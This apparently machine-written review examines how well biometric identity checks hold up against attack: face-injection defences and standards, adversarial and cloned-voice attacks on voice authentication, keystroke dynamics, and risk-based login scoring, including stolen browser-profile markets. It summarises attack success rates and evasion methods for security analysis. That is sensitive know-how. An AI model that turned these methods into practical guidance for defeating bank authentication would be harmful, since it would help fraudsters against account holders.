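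Attestation assumes that an attacker, who may own the phone and have unlimited time with it, can't extract the key or corrupt the system while the phone still produces a signed statement that it is intact. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often this assumption fails for face checks, and the European test won't provide one because it excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements. Requiring attestation also shuts out customers whose devices can't provide it. The EAB experts quoted by Biometric Update think signing in the camera's firmware is technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, because many webcams and built-in cameras are unprotected.

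Attestation has the strongest argument of the defences described here but the least published evidence. Gesture checks and camera fingerprints have measured results, but only against attackers who made no special effort to get around them.

### Standards and official tests

The European specification separates the injection attack method, the route by which forged data gets in, from the injection attack instrument, the forged data itself. Virtual camera detection defends against a method, and a deepfake detector defends against an instrument. A laboratory grades each successful attack by the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge it took, and by how easily the attacker could get the product and the victim's biometric data. The laboratory also tests the product with genuine users, so a vendor can't pass by rejecting everyone.

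CEN, the European standards body, approved the specification in October 2024 for an initial three years. CEN's members were to comment in late 2026 on whether it should become a full European standard. The laboratory iBeta has begun testing products against the specification, up to its Level 3 (*iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, Biometric Update, 2026).

According to Rantahalvari and colleagues, European rules for checking identities remotely require trust service providers, such as companies that issue electronic signatures, to have their injection defences independently tested against the CEN specification. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that providers with the EU's "qualified" status have until the end of 2026 to complete tests covering presentation attacks, injection attacks and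 matcher performance.

The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is less advanced. ISO (2025) circulated a first working draft in April 2025, and the comment period closed that June. In mid-2026 ISO still listed it at the same working-draft stage. Its scope was nearly the same as that of the European text, and it also excluded cryptographic mechanisms. iBeta expects publication in 2027, which looks tight because a working draft normally still has to pass committee and national votes. ISO has also approved a separate project on how to test and report the detection of biometric deepfakes.

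Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reported in September that the US Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) would explicitly target deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. A summary of the department's announcement on Newsroom America lists staggered applications for document validation, selfie matching, attack detection and "deepfake data sharing". There are no results yet. The value of the results will depend largely on how the deepfakes reach the products, because a deepfake played on a tablet in front of a phone is still a presentation attack.

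In a 2024 request for new ideas, DHS said that few detectors stayed reliable across the various ways of generating live deepfakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams*. In April 2026, NIST advertised for a researcher to improve the measurement of real-time deepfake detection and injection prevention, according to Michigan Tech's *PREP0003810 Research Associate* (2026).

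### Attack counts and success rates

The industry's favourite figures count attempted attacks, which doesn't show how many succeeded. For example, a market report that Biometric Update produced with the research firm Goode Intelligence forecasts more than four billion injection attacks by 2028, and both companies sell the report. Vendors' own counts include only the attacks their software noticed. Security companies have also reported that criminals sell ready-made kits for injecting face swaps, but those companies often sell the defences. Firc and colleagues cite the famous case of a $25 million transfer after a video call with a deepfaked finance chief, but it is poor evidence here because the fake fooled an employee rather than a face check.

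A useful test would measure how often attacks succeed at different levels of control over the device. An independent laboratory would take several commercial products at the settings their customers use and inject video first from an ordinary computer with a virtual camera, then from a phone the testers had fully compromised, and finally from a phone that passes attestation. The fakes should include replayed recordings and the output of several face-swap tools, at least two of them newer than the product's last update. A few hundred volunteers of different ages and skin tones would supply genuine sessions on their own phones, and the laboratory would count every timeout. It would publish the attack success rate for each route and each kind of fake separately, along with the share of genuine users each product rejected.

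The testers would need about 300 independent attempts per combination. If several products stopped every attempt on the compromised phone while accepting at least 95% of genuine users, the vendors would be right that a server can judge video from a device it doesn't control. If they did so only where attestation worked, FaceTec would be right to want mandatory device checks, and banks would have to decide what to do about customers on old phones and PCs. If injected video got through even there, EPIC and the ACLU would have the stronger case for their preference, which is to compare the face on the customer's phone and send the bank no video.

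## Do test results hold against attackers who adapt?

Most published error rates for voice, face and injection checks come from running a fixed set of attacks against the system and counting how many get past. A real attacker can drop the attacks that fail and look for better ones.

### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a test set contains k kinds of attack. If kind i makes up a share wᵢ of the set and gets through at a rate pᵢ, the published error rate is

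average = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

An opponent who knows which kind works best succeeds at the highest of the rates p₁ to pₖ, whatever the weights.

A detector's average miss rate can be far lower than its miss rate on one kind of fake. Selvarajan and colleagues report that Neural Defend's voice-clone detector missed 665 of 788,227 fakes from 31 generators, or 0.08%. But 635 of those misses came from one family of generators, which supplied only 12,601 of the fakes. The detector missed 5% of that family's fakes, 60 times the average rate. If the family had supplied a tenth of the collection, the overall miss rate would have been about 0.5%.

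The 5% figure is the worst rate only among the attacks the testers had. Selvarajan and colleagues state that their test doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector. The ASVspoof 5 data included two kinds of audio filter designed to mislead a model, and the detector caught at least 99.9% of each. But the filters date from the 2024 challenge, so they were past attacks, like the rest, for a detector on sale in 2026.

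### Perturbations and cloned voices

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen so that a model gives the wrong answer while a person notices little or nothing. Given a sound file x, the attacker looks for a change δ, within a size limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that makes the model accept x + δ. Random noise of the same size usually would not change the decision. The attacker can target the matcher, so that a stranger's voice scores like the customer's, or the detector, so that a clone passes as genuine speech.

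Kamel and colleagues, who surveyed 86 studies and literature up to March 2026, found that such attacks often succeed more than 95% of the time when the attacker has full access to the model and feeds the altered file directly into it. They succeed much less often when a loudspeaker plays the file into a room. An attack by Li and others in 2020 worked 98% of the time with files and 50% over the air, and one by Xiao and others in 2025 fell from 95.1% to 50%. The changes to the audio are so small that room noise or a timing shift of under a millisecond can disrupt them. A 50% success rate is still high for an attack on an authentication system, and an attack called PhyTalker reached 85% over the air without access to the target model's parameters.

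An attacker with a cloned voice needs no access to the model, because the clone imitates the customer instead of exploiting a quirk of one network. Clones also survive playback better. Neural Defend's detector did far worse on clones that had been played and re-recorded, so we can't rely on Kamel and colleagues' expectation that a loudspeaker and microphone make a clone's flaws easier to detect.

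The survey probably overstates somewhat how often attacks succeed. It favours papers that propose a new attack, and researchers seldom publish attacks that fail. The success rates also come from tests on different models and recordings, and Kamel and colleagues did not rerun the attacks under common conditions.

The failure of attacks played through the air is more reassuring for a smart speaker maker than for a bank, because an attacker can call a bank's voice line from a computer or inject audio into its app without playing anything in a room. The remaining obstacle is that the attacker doesn't know the bank's model.

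### Six tries against a voice check

In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tested how much protection that obstacle gives. They assumed a bank that asks for a random phrase, tells callers only whether they were accepted, and blocks the account after a few failures. A cloned voice had to pass a speaker matcher, a clone detector and a check that it had said the right words.

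One study altered 474 good-quality voice clones of 48 speakers from a 2019 collection, without querying the systems under test. It then ran the original and altered clones against 14 published detectors and five matchers, including Amazon's commercial Voice ID.

Two of the detectors each accepted 1.9% of the unaltered clones, so an ordinary test would have ranked them equal. After the alteration, one accepted 11.6% and the other 65.8%. The alteration only slightly reduced how often Amazon's matcher accepted the clones, from 69.2% to 65.3%.

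The study became known for a success rate of 99% within six tries. Kassis and Hengartner calculated this rate as 1 − (1 − p)⁶, where p is their estimate of the chance that one clone passes all three checks, rather than observing it over six tries. The table shows the range of their results, with the single-try rates calculated from the published figures.

| Clones and systems | One try | Three tries | Six tries |
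|---|---|---|---|
| Altered clones, weakest pairing of detector and matcher | 57% | 91.8% | 99.3% |
| Altered clones, strongest pairing | 1.7% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Unaltered clones, weakest pairing | 4.0% | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The University of Waterloo's press release *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* rightly attributes the 99% to "less sophisticated" systems. All 14 detectors were trained on the same 2019 challenge data, and two vendors never replied to the researchers' requests for access. Amazon's product had no detector at the time, so the researchers paired it with the published ones. Amazon later added one, and AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives May 20, 2026 as the end of support for the service. The 99% therefore doesn't describe any product a bank could buy today. The change in ranking is the more lasting result, because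 it shows that how well a detector does against ordinary clones can be a poor guide to how well it does against altered ones.

Kamel and colleagues describe this attack as working over the air, but Kassis and Hengartner tested files sent directly and calls over a phone network. In the phone tests, the most robust detector accepted 6.0% of altered clones and 1.5% of unaltered ones.

### Speech made to evade detectors

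Since then, researchers have built evasion into the speech generator itself. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) lists speech generation designed to defeat detectors as a separate research task.

In *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026) adapted a generator to evade one detector, raising its equal error rate (EER) from 5.8% to 39.05%, where guessing would give 50%. The EER of a second detector, not used to adapt the generator, rose from 0.85% to 21.09%. Targeting two detectors at once raised the uninvolved detector's EER slightly further, to 23.26%, and one of the two targets flagged only 7% of the fakes. Listeners also rated the evasive speech as better than the original generator's, so an attacker may not have to sacrifice quality to evade detection.

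Part of the rise may have occurred because the modified generator was unfamiliar to the detectors. All three had learned to recognize fakes only from its original version, and detectors often fail on generators that are new to them. The experiment had no comparison with a generator modified for some other reason, so it can't separate evasion from unfamiliarity. It also used research detectors and digital files, and didn't test whether the speech would pass a speaker matcher.

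### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If every try had a 3.3% chance, the rate for Idemia's face check in the US government's 2025 test, independently of the others, ten tries would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.033)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.967¹⁰ ≈ 28.5%

| Chance per try | 3 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 5.0% | 15.8% | 82.0% |
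| 3.3% | 9.6% | 28.5% | 96.5% |
| 7% (the most NIST recommends) | 19.6% | 51.6% | 99.9% |

Real tries are not independent, because whatever gives a mask away the first time will probably give it away again when the attacker shows it to the same camera. In the extreme case, 3.3% of masks always work and the rest never do, so an attacker with one mask has a 3.3% chance of getting in, with one try or ten.

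More generally, let P be the success rate for a particular fake and customer, which varies from case to case around an average E[P]. If the tries are independent once P is fixed, then

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − E[(1 − P)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[P])ⁿ

The inequality holds because (1 − P)ⁿ curves upwards, so spreading out P raises the average of (1 − P)ⁿ. Clustering therefore lowers the attacker's chance on any one account, here to between 3.3% and 28.5%. In 2021, the clones that Microsoft's Azure accepted clustered on certain speakers. Kassis and Hengartner assumed that tries are independent because an attacker can draw on many cloning tools and recordings. Their six-try figures are probably too high for an attacker who keeps using one tool.

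If an attacker changes the fake after every rejection, later tries have better odds than the first, and the total chance of success can exceed 28.5%. This is easier when the system displays a score or a reason for the rejection.

Attempt limits help in both cases. Stopping after three tries instead of ten cuts the attacker's chance of getting in from 28.5% to 9.6%, and leaves an adapting attacker little to learn from. But the limit has to be on total tries, because a bank that allows three a day gives an attacker 90 in a month. At 3.3% each, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 95%.

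A limit on each account also doesn't stop an attacker who tries many accounts once each. If each try has a 3.3% chance of success, trying 1,000 accounts yields 33 successes on average, whether or not the tries are independent. To stop this, the bank would have to notice that the tries share a device, a phone number or a network.

Limits on failed attempts also lock out honest customers. If a matcher wrongly rejected 4% of genuine calls and the rejections were independent, about one customer in 16,000 would be rejected three times in a row. But someone with a heavy cold will fail all three, so lockouts will be more common than that. Anyone can also lock a customer out deliberately by calling in their name and failing.

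### What a formal guarantee covers

The usual formal guarantee starts from a set of allowed changes, such as every change to a sound file smaller than ε, and proves that none of them alters the model's decision:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This covers an opponent who picks the worst case in the set. A cloned voice is outside the set because it is a new recording, not a slightly altered old one. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing techniques of this kind generally can't handle synthetic speech.

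Their own method gives a guarantee about probabilities. They draw thousands of clips at random from a speech generator, varying the text and sometimes the settings, and record Z, the probability that the detector assigns to a clip being genuine. The detector makes a mistake when Z is above 1/2. For any positive number t,

P(Z > 1/2) ≤ E[e^(t(Z − 1/2))]

because the exponential is more than 1 whenever the detector errs and is never negative. Kushnir and colleagues estimate the right-hand side from the clips, add a safety margin and look for the t that gives the lowest value. The result is an upper bound on the detector's error rate for that generator, with a calculated chance that the bound itself is wrong.

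After Kushnir and colleagues retrained the detector on some speech from ElevenLabs, a commercial generator, the upper bound on the share of its fakes that pass fell from 33% to 20%. For another generator, CosyVoice, the bound fell from 52% to 27%. Even with a bound of 20%, as many as one fake in five could pass. The true error rates may be much lower, and Kushnir and colleagues say it is difficult to tell whether a high bound is loose or the detector is weak.

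They also bounded the effect of ordinary distortions. They could guarantee an error rate below 1% for 99% of the test clips under a mild filter that removes high frequencies, but for only 9% under room echo, even though the detector had been trained on echoing speech.

These bounds all concern random draws, so they don't cover an attacker who chooses the worst case. Even if the bound for a generator were 0.1%, far better than any of those above, one clip in a thousand could still pass, and an attacker who could find out which clips pass would need only one. The attacker could also alter a clip in a way that random sampling would practically never produce. Each bound also holds only for the generator that supplied the clips. Kushnir and colleagues describe the method as covering unseen generators, which is true of generators missing from the detector's training data, but it can't give a bound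 for a generator that doesn't exist yet, because nobody can draw samples from it.

### Secrecy, retraining and rate limits

Defenders can reply that a bank needs to make attacks expensive, not impossible. It keeps its model secret, retrains it often and limits the number of tries.

Keeping a detector secret helps protect it against perturbations. Kassis and Hengartner found that perturbations tuned on one detector rarely worked on another. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the error rate was still 21% on a detector the attackers had not used, about half the rate on the one they had. Other attacks need no inside knowledge. In *DeePen*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) tested commercial detectors with an ordinary customer's access and found at least one simple change to the audio that fooled each of them. Kamel and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded up to 89.3% of the time against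 commercial speaker-recognition services, including Azure's, without sending the target any trial queries.

Retraining has had mixed results. Müller, Kawa and colleagues retrained a research detector on their own 17 changes, which fixed some weaknesses and left others. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) compares a detector hardened during training with an ordinary one, against an attacker who has full access and knows about the defence. Under attack, the hardened detector's EER rose from 0.53% to 7.93%, and the ordinary one's from 1.19% to 22.10%. The hardened detector's error under attack was almost two-thirds lower than the ordinary one's, but still 15 times higher than on the clean test.

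The best evidence for the defenders comes from a vendor, Resemble AI. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the company automatically searches for everyday audio distortions that mislead its own detector, retrains the detector on them and searches again. Of the 4,847 combinations of distortions that left the speech intelligible and the speaker recognisable, the 100 that moved the score most all made genuine speech look fake. An impostor needs to make fake speech look genuine, which was much harder. However, the search began with only four genuine clips and four fakes, it used no distortions computed from the detector's internals, and the company gives no figures for the retrained detector. The false alarms could also matter to a bank, since honest callers on bad lines might trigger them.

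Rate limits stop attacks that need thousands of queries, as one well-known method does according to Kamel and colleagues. They do less against attacks prepared elsewhere, such as Kassis and Hengartner's alteration, which took about four seconds per clip and required no earlier contact with the target.

The three measures raise different costs. Secrecy and retraining make an attack more expensive to develop, and the attacker can spread that expense over many victims. Rate limits reduce the chance of success on each account. If developing an attack costs F, it succeeds on a share q of accounts and each success brings in G, the attacker breaks even after

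N = F / (q × G)

accounts, ignoring the cost of each call. With invented figures of $50,000, 10% and $2,000, that is 250 accounts. A bank that retrains its detector, or notices the pattern, before the attacker has tried 250 accounts makes the attack unprofitable. Capping what a caller can move at $200 would raise the number to 2,500. But for a single account holding $5 million, the expected gain from the first attempt is $500,000, ten times the cost of developing the attack, so retraining afterwards comes too late.

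## Can typing, movement and anomaly scores carry an access decision?

An attacker who gets past a face or voice check still has to use the account, so a bank can keep checking the session with behavioural biometrics and anomaly scores. But people's behaviour varies from day to day, which makes these scores much noisier than a good face matcher's.

### From key presses to a score

Keystroke dynamics means recognising people by how they type. A keyboard records when each key goes down and comes up, and a program uses these times to calculate the hold time (how long a key stays down) and the flight time (the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next). The flight time is negative when a fast typist presses a key before releasing the last one. Touchscreens can also record the position, size and pressure of each touch.

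Dimaratos and Pöhn (2024), in *Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods*, describe much the same two phases as for a voice. The system first builds a template from the timings in several samples of the user's typing, then compares each new sample with it. One of the simplest comparisons adds up how far each new timing x is from the user's average m, in units of that user's normal variation s:

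D = |x₁ − m₁| / s₁ + … + |xₙ − mₙ| / sₙ

Here is an invented example for the word "cat", in milliseconds:

| Timing | Owner's average | Owner's variation | Owner today | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold "c" | 95 | 10 | 100 | 75 |
| Gap "c" to "a" | 60 | 20 | 80 | 120 |
| Hold "a" | 110 | 10 | 105 | 100 |
| Gap "a" to "t" | 40 | 10 | 45 | 90 |
| Hold "t" | 90 | 15 | 75 | 105 |

The owner's distance is 3.5 and the stranger's is 12, so a system that allows distances up to 6 accepts the owner and rejects the stranger. The stranger misses the first gap by 60 milliseconds and the second by 50, but the second miss adds more to the distance because the owner's timing varies less there. Newer systems replace this sum with a neural network that turns the timings into an embedding, much as a speaker matcher does with a voice.

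Typists are easier to recognize from a password than from free text, such as an email, because every password sample contains the same keys in the same order. A free-text sample may lack the key pairs best represented in the template, and the pause before a word depends on what the writer is thinking about. *Keystroke Biometrics in Response to Fake News Propagation in a Global Pandemic* (2020) reports that an early system by Monrose and Rubin correctly identified typists 90% of the time from fixed text and 23% from free text.

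### How accurate typing checks are

The newest figures, from October 2026, are in Dibya, Minar and colleagues' *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*. For fixed text, they used recordings from 2009 of 133 people typing "greyc laboratory" over 110 days. They trained their model on the first quarter of each person's sessions and tested it on the last 60%, recorded weeks or months later, which gave an EER of 3.77%. For free text, with 75 people, the EER was 10.05%. With the threshold set to accept 5% of other people, the free-text system accepted 83.53% of genuine users.

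The free-text result looks solid for a data set of that size, but the fixed-text figures conflict. The paper gives the share of genuine users accepted, at the threshold that accepts 5% of impostors, as 96.87% in one table and 88.26% in another. Only the higher figure fits an EER of 3.77%, because loosening the threshold beyond the equal-error point can't reject more genuine users. If the lower figure is right, the EER is between 5% and 12%.

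The other problem is that the model's most important input was the day of the week, even though a thief can log in on any day. The hour of the day ranked sixth. Dibya and colleagues take this to mean that people type differently on Mondays and Fridays. It seems at least as likely that volunteers tended to come in on their own regular days, and that the model partly learned the experiment's timetable.

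A month earlier, *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reported far worse results. Each week for eight weeks, 85 volunteers typed 40 passwords of six to 12 characters, four times each. Four matchers, from the simple distance above to a Transformer network, had EERs between 14.6% and 27.2% when the enrolment and test samples came from the same week.

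Test design explains part of the gap. Parkinson and colleagues tested on people whose typing the models had never seen, just as a bank's model would be unfamiliar with a thief. Dibya and colleagues' impostors were apparently the other people in the data set, whose earlier sessions the model had learned from. However, Parkinson and colleagues trained on only about 51 people at a time with one consumer graphics card, and they call the accuracy of their two neural networks a lower bound.

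More training data helps. *Keystroke Biometrics in Response to Fake News Propagation in a Global Pandemic* reports error rates under 5% on free text once large training collections were available. The survey *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023) describes the largest of these, with 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 people. But the participants copied sentences from the screen, so the data lacks most of the thinking pauses that make ordinary writing hard to match.

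Even the better numbers are far from what face matchers achieve:

| System | Strangers accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Face matcher ranked 112th in NIST's test | 0.0001% | 1.08% |
| Password typing, Dibya and colleagues | 5% | 3.1% or 11.7% |
| Free typing, Dibya and colleagues | 5% | 16.5% |
| Password typing, best matcher of Parkinson and colleagues | 1% | 79.7% |
| Same matcher, stricter threshold | 0.1% | 93.9% |

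NIST allows a system to accept at most one stranger in 10,000. Dimaratos and Pöhn cite a European access-control standard that allows at most one in 100,000 while rejecting no more than 1% of genuine users. A 5% false acceptance rate is 500 times the first limit and 5,000 times the second.

A typing check is usually added to a password, so any impostor it checks has already stolen the password. Stopping 95% of those impostors is useful, but it doesn't justify dropping the password or letting typing alone open an account.

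### Mouse, touch and gait

The same steps apply to other kinds of behaviour. Systems can measure the speed and curvature of mouse movements and the pause before a click, or the length, angle and pressure of a swipe on a touchscreen. A phone's motion sensors can record the rhythm of its owner's walk or the way they raise the phone for a selfie.

Richer sensors can make these checks much more accurate. In *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion*, Hyakuda and Jing (2026) built a glove that measures finger pressure and hand motion around each key press, and they did not use key timing. They trained the system on a desktop keyboard and tested it on a laptop on a later day. After three keystrokes, or about three quarters of a second of typing, the EER was 0.53%.

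Ten people took part and only one played the genuine user, so the figure measures how well the system tells one person from nine others. It varied a lot depending on which of the nine was the impostor. The system also needs gloves with pressure sensors, which bank customers don't wear. According to Hyakuda and Jing, a phone's or watch's own sensors detect the movement of the whole device or arm but not of individual fingers. They did not test whether somebody could copy the genuine user's pressure and motion.

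### Imitated typing

All the error rates so far come from strangers who were not imitating the user's typing. Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026) report in *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* that early evaluations generally assumed no imitation either, until studies from about 2010 onwards showed that even simple generated timings could raise false acceptances substantially.

Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, lists four earlier attacks on typing checks, with success rates from 20% to somewhat above 60%. The lowest rate, 20–40%, is uncertain because *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) reports 80% or more for what appears to be the same experiment, in which untrained people copied a target's typing with the help of a feedback tool.

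Two studies from 2026 tested a different question, which is whether a person or a machine did the typing:

| Test | Who or what tried to pass | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson and colleagues, Dibya and colleagues | strangers typing as themselves | Is this the account holder? | EERs from 3.77% to 37.1% |
| Tey and others | imitators with the target's profile | Is this the account holder? | 20–40% or at least 80% passed |
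| Serwadda and others | samples generated from general typing statistics | Is this the account holder? | about 50% passed |
| Monaco and others | samples generated from the target's profile | Is this the account holder? | about 60% passed |
| Condrey | samples generated from other people's typing | Did a person type this? | at least 99.8% passed |
| Lotto and colleagues | generated samples, some modelled on the recorded victim | Did a person type this? | AUC from 0.71 to above 0.9 |

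Condrey, of the company Writerslogic, tested five classifiers meant to catch students who submit AI-written essays. The classifiers perfectly separated 13,000 human typing sessions from crude automated typing, but they classified as human almost all of 2,000 generated samples that were more lifelike. Stricter settings didn't fix this. A version that judged only how much typing speed varied still passed 44% of the hardest samples at a threshold that rejected a third of real typists.

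Lotto and colleagues got much better results, mainly because they trained their detectors on the kind of fake they were looking for. They studied USB devices that pose as keyboards and type commands into a computer. They took 18,816 human sessions and made synthetic copies with the same text but different timings, so that a detector could not use the words to tell them apart. They trained some of the generators on typing by the person whose session was being imitated. Of these tests, this came closest to an attack that uses recordings of the victim's typing.

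A detector trained on a single generator often failed on others, as clone detectors do with new voices. After training on a mixture of four generators, a detector that saw 70 keystrokes had an AUC above 0.9 against most generators, 0.887 against one and about 0.71 against two more. Those two were among the simpler generators in the study, so an attacker apparently doesn't need the most advanced software. The detector had even trained on samples from one of the two. The tests were offline, with no physical device injecting the keystrokes, and delays in real hardware might make the fakes easier or harder to spot.

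Neither study helps against a human thief, who would pass any test that only checks whether the user is human. The newest identity checks also have no results against imitation. Dibya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an impostor who uses generative AI to copy a particular user's rhythm.

### Scoring how usual a login looks

Large online services commonly use anomaly scores to decide how much proof to ask for, a practice called risk-based authentication. At low risk, the password is enough. At medium risk, the service asks for further proof, such as a code, and at high risk it may refuse access. *SoK* (2025), an overview of web tracking, gives the example of a thief whose graphics hardware doesn't match that of the customer's usual computer.

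Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, measured this on a login service of the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor, using 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million customers. They used a formula by Freeman and others, similar to one that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn appear to have used:

risk = [p(x₁) / p(x₁ | customer)] × … × [p(xₙ) / p(xₙ | customer)] × a

Each x is a feature of the login, such as its network or browser. The top of each fraction is the share of all logins at the service that have this feature, and the bottom is the share of this customer's logins that have it. The last factor, a, reflects how often the customer logs in and how likely they are to be a target, so it is the same for every login to an account.

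Suppose the customer's home network accounts for 0.1% of all logins and 90% of their own, and their browser accounts for 20% of all logins and 80% of their own. Leaving out a, the risk is (0.1/90) × (20/80), or about 0.0003. A thief then logs in from a network behind 2% of all logins, using a browser behind 20% of them. The customer has never used either, so their shares of the customer's logins are set to small stand-in values, say 0.1% for the network and 1% for the browser. The risk is now (2/0.1) × (20/1) = 400, more than a million times higher. If the thief copies only the customer's browser, the risk drops to (2/0.1) × (20/80) = 5.

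This method uses counts rather than deep learning. Wiefling and colleagues also tried machine-learning anomaly detectors, but the median customer had logged in only twice, which gave most of the detectors too little data to learn from.

They then measured how often honest customers would have to prove themselves again. The table is for customers with 12 earlier logins, and every attacker in it already has the password:

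| Attacker | Share stopped | Typical customer asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in from anywhere in the world | 99% | every 6th login |
| Uses an address in the customer's country | 99% | every 4th login |
| Also matches the likely device and browser | 99% | every 4th login |
| Real takeovers, replayed | 78% | every 6th login |
| Real takeovers, replayed | 90% | every login |

*What's in Score for Website Users* (2021), an earlier study of a small website, had found much the same for simulated attackers.

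The first three rows are simulations. The last two are stronger evidence because they replay 87 real takeovers found by the company's security team, though they leave out takeovers that nobody noticed, which may well have looked more normal. Even among the detected takeovers, 19 of the 87 would have passed at the setting that asks honest customers for extra proof of identity at one login in six. People who rarely log in fare worse than the table suggests. When the system aimed to stop 99% of the better-informed attackers, it asked daily users for extra proof at one login in four, and people who logged in once a week or less almost every time.

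Wiefling and colleagues scored only the network address and the browser. Banks can add checks on the payment, such as whether it has a new payee, an odd hour or an amount far above normal. They can also measure how long a signal takes to reach the device and return. A thief can get a Norwegian address by connecting through a relay, but the extra distance adds a detectable delay unless the relay is a device near the customer.

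### Stolen browser profiles

The formula assumes that a thief doesn't know what is usual for the customer, but criminals have been selling that information. For *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020), Campobasso and Allodi got access to an invite-only Russian market with profiles of more than 260,000 internet users. Malware on the victims' computers had collected their passwords, cookies and browser fingerprints (the mix of settings, fonts and hardware that makes a browser recognisable). The market updated the profiles as victims changed their passwords or software, and supplied a browser extension that made the buyer's browser look like the victim's.

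In a follow-up, *Know Your Cybercriminal*, Campobasso and Allodi (2023) monitored the market for 161 days. The market removed each profile after one sale, so they could count sales from the listings that disappeared. They estimate up to 700 sales a day, worth up to $4,000 in total, or about $6 a profile. Buyers favoured North American victims and accounts that held cryptocurrency.

Another market, Genesis, had sold data from more than 1.5 million computers, including logins for over 80 million accounts, by the time US authorities seized its domains in April 2023, according to Axios' *DOJ seizes stolen passwords marketplace Genesis Market* (2023). The US Department of Justice said the device fingerprints sold there got around many websites' anti-fraud systems.

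None of this gives a success rate. Buyers kept paying for five months, which suggests the profiles worked at least some of the time, and Campobasso and Allodi cite experiments in which real login services were vulnerable to similar copying. They also cite a finding that attacks using profile data from phishing sites were 40 times as likely to succeed as attacks with leaked passwords. That comparison probably overstates the advantage of having a profile, because a freshly phished password is also much more likely to still work than an old leaked one.

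The information a bank uses to judge what is usual for a customer can be stolen from the customer's own computer along with the password. An anomaly score still stops attackers who don't bother to imitate the customer, and they are the large majority. In the Telenor data, 97% of the identified attacks came from outside the customer's country.

### Why most alarms are false

The rarity of fraud limits anomaly scores as it does clone detectors. Suppose a bank has a million sessions, of which 100 are fraudulent, and a detector that catches 90% of fraud and flags 1% of honest sessions. It flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so

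share of alarms that are real = 90 / (90 + 9,999) = 90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

About 111 of every 112 alarms are for honest customers. For half the alarms to be real, the bank would need a detector that flags only about one in 11,000 honest sessions.

Real fraud may be even rarer. The Telenor data had 87 confirmed takeovers in 12.5 million successful logins, or about seven in a million. At that rate, roughly one in 1,600 of the same detector's alarms would be real. Typing does worse still. If the bank used Dibya and colleagues' free-text system at its 5% threshold to judge each of the million sessions once, it would catch 95 of the 100 thieves, assuming they typed like ordinary strangers, but it would also flag about 165,000 honest customers.

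Checking a customer repeatedly during a session raises the chance of a false alarm. If a session had ten independent checks, each wrongly flagging 16.5% of customers, about 83% of honest sessions would trigger at least one alarm. The true figure would be lower because checks on the same person are far from independent, but a bank would still have to average over many keystrokes before acting on the results.

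Dibya and colleagues assume the reverse, that impostor attempts far outnumber genuine ones. That can be true of login attempts as a whole, since 18.8 million of Telenor's 31.3 million failed, but it isn't true of the sessions that follow a successful login, which their free-text system is supposed to monitor.

A session that raises no alarm is less likely to be fraudulent, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. In the million-session example, 989,911 sessions raise no alarm, and ten of them are fraudulent. The chance of fraud in such a session is about one in 99,000, down from one in 10,000. That tenfold reduction comes entirely from the 90% catch rate, and it disappears if the thief has bought the customer's profile.

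### Profiles that change

People's typing changes as they practise, tire or buy a new keyboard. Parkinson and colleagues tested four matchers, and the error of each rose every week, by about 1.7 percentage points. After seven weeks, their equal error rates were between 25.5% and 37.1%. The ranking of the four never changed, so the researchers advise choosing a matcher by its same-day accuracy and re-enrolling people to deal with ageing.

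Dibya and colleagues found no such decline when they ran a similar simple matcher on their data, where the error stayed near 18.5% for 90 days. Practice may explain the difference. Their volunteers typed one phrase over and over, while Parkinson and colleagues' volunteers typed 40 passwords four times a week and were probably still learning them. If so, a typing profile built on a customer's everyday password should stay accurate longer than one built on a new password.

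Letting the profile adapt as the customer's behaviour changes would help, but the profile could then adapt to an intruder too. If each accepted session moves the stored average a tenth of the way towards the new sample, seven sessions by the same intruder move it about half the way from the customer's typical behaviour to the intruder's. Security researchers call the slow version of this frog-boiling. Dibya and colleagues' system limits it by penalising updates that move the profile far from the original, which also limits how far the profile can adapt to an honest customer. They did not test whether the penalty stops intruders.

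Login histories have the same weakness. Wiefling and colleagues found that eight stored logins per customer were enough for a stable system. With a history that short, an intruder who logs in once supplies an eighth of it, so the next attempt from the same place looks much less suspicious. A bank can avoid this by adding a session to the profile only after the customer has also passed a stronger check.

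### Software that acts for the customer

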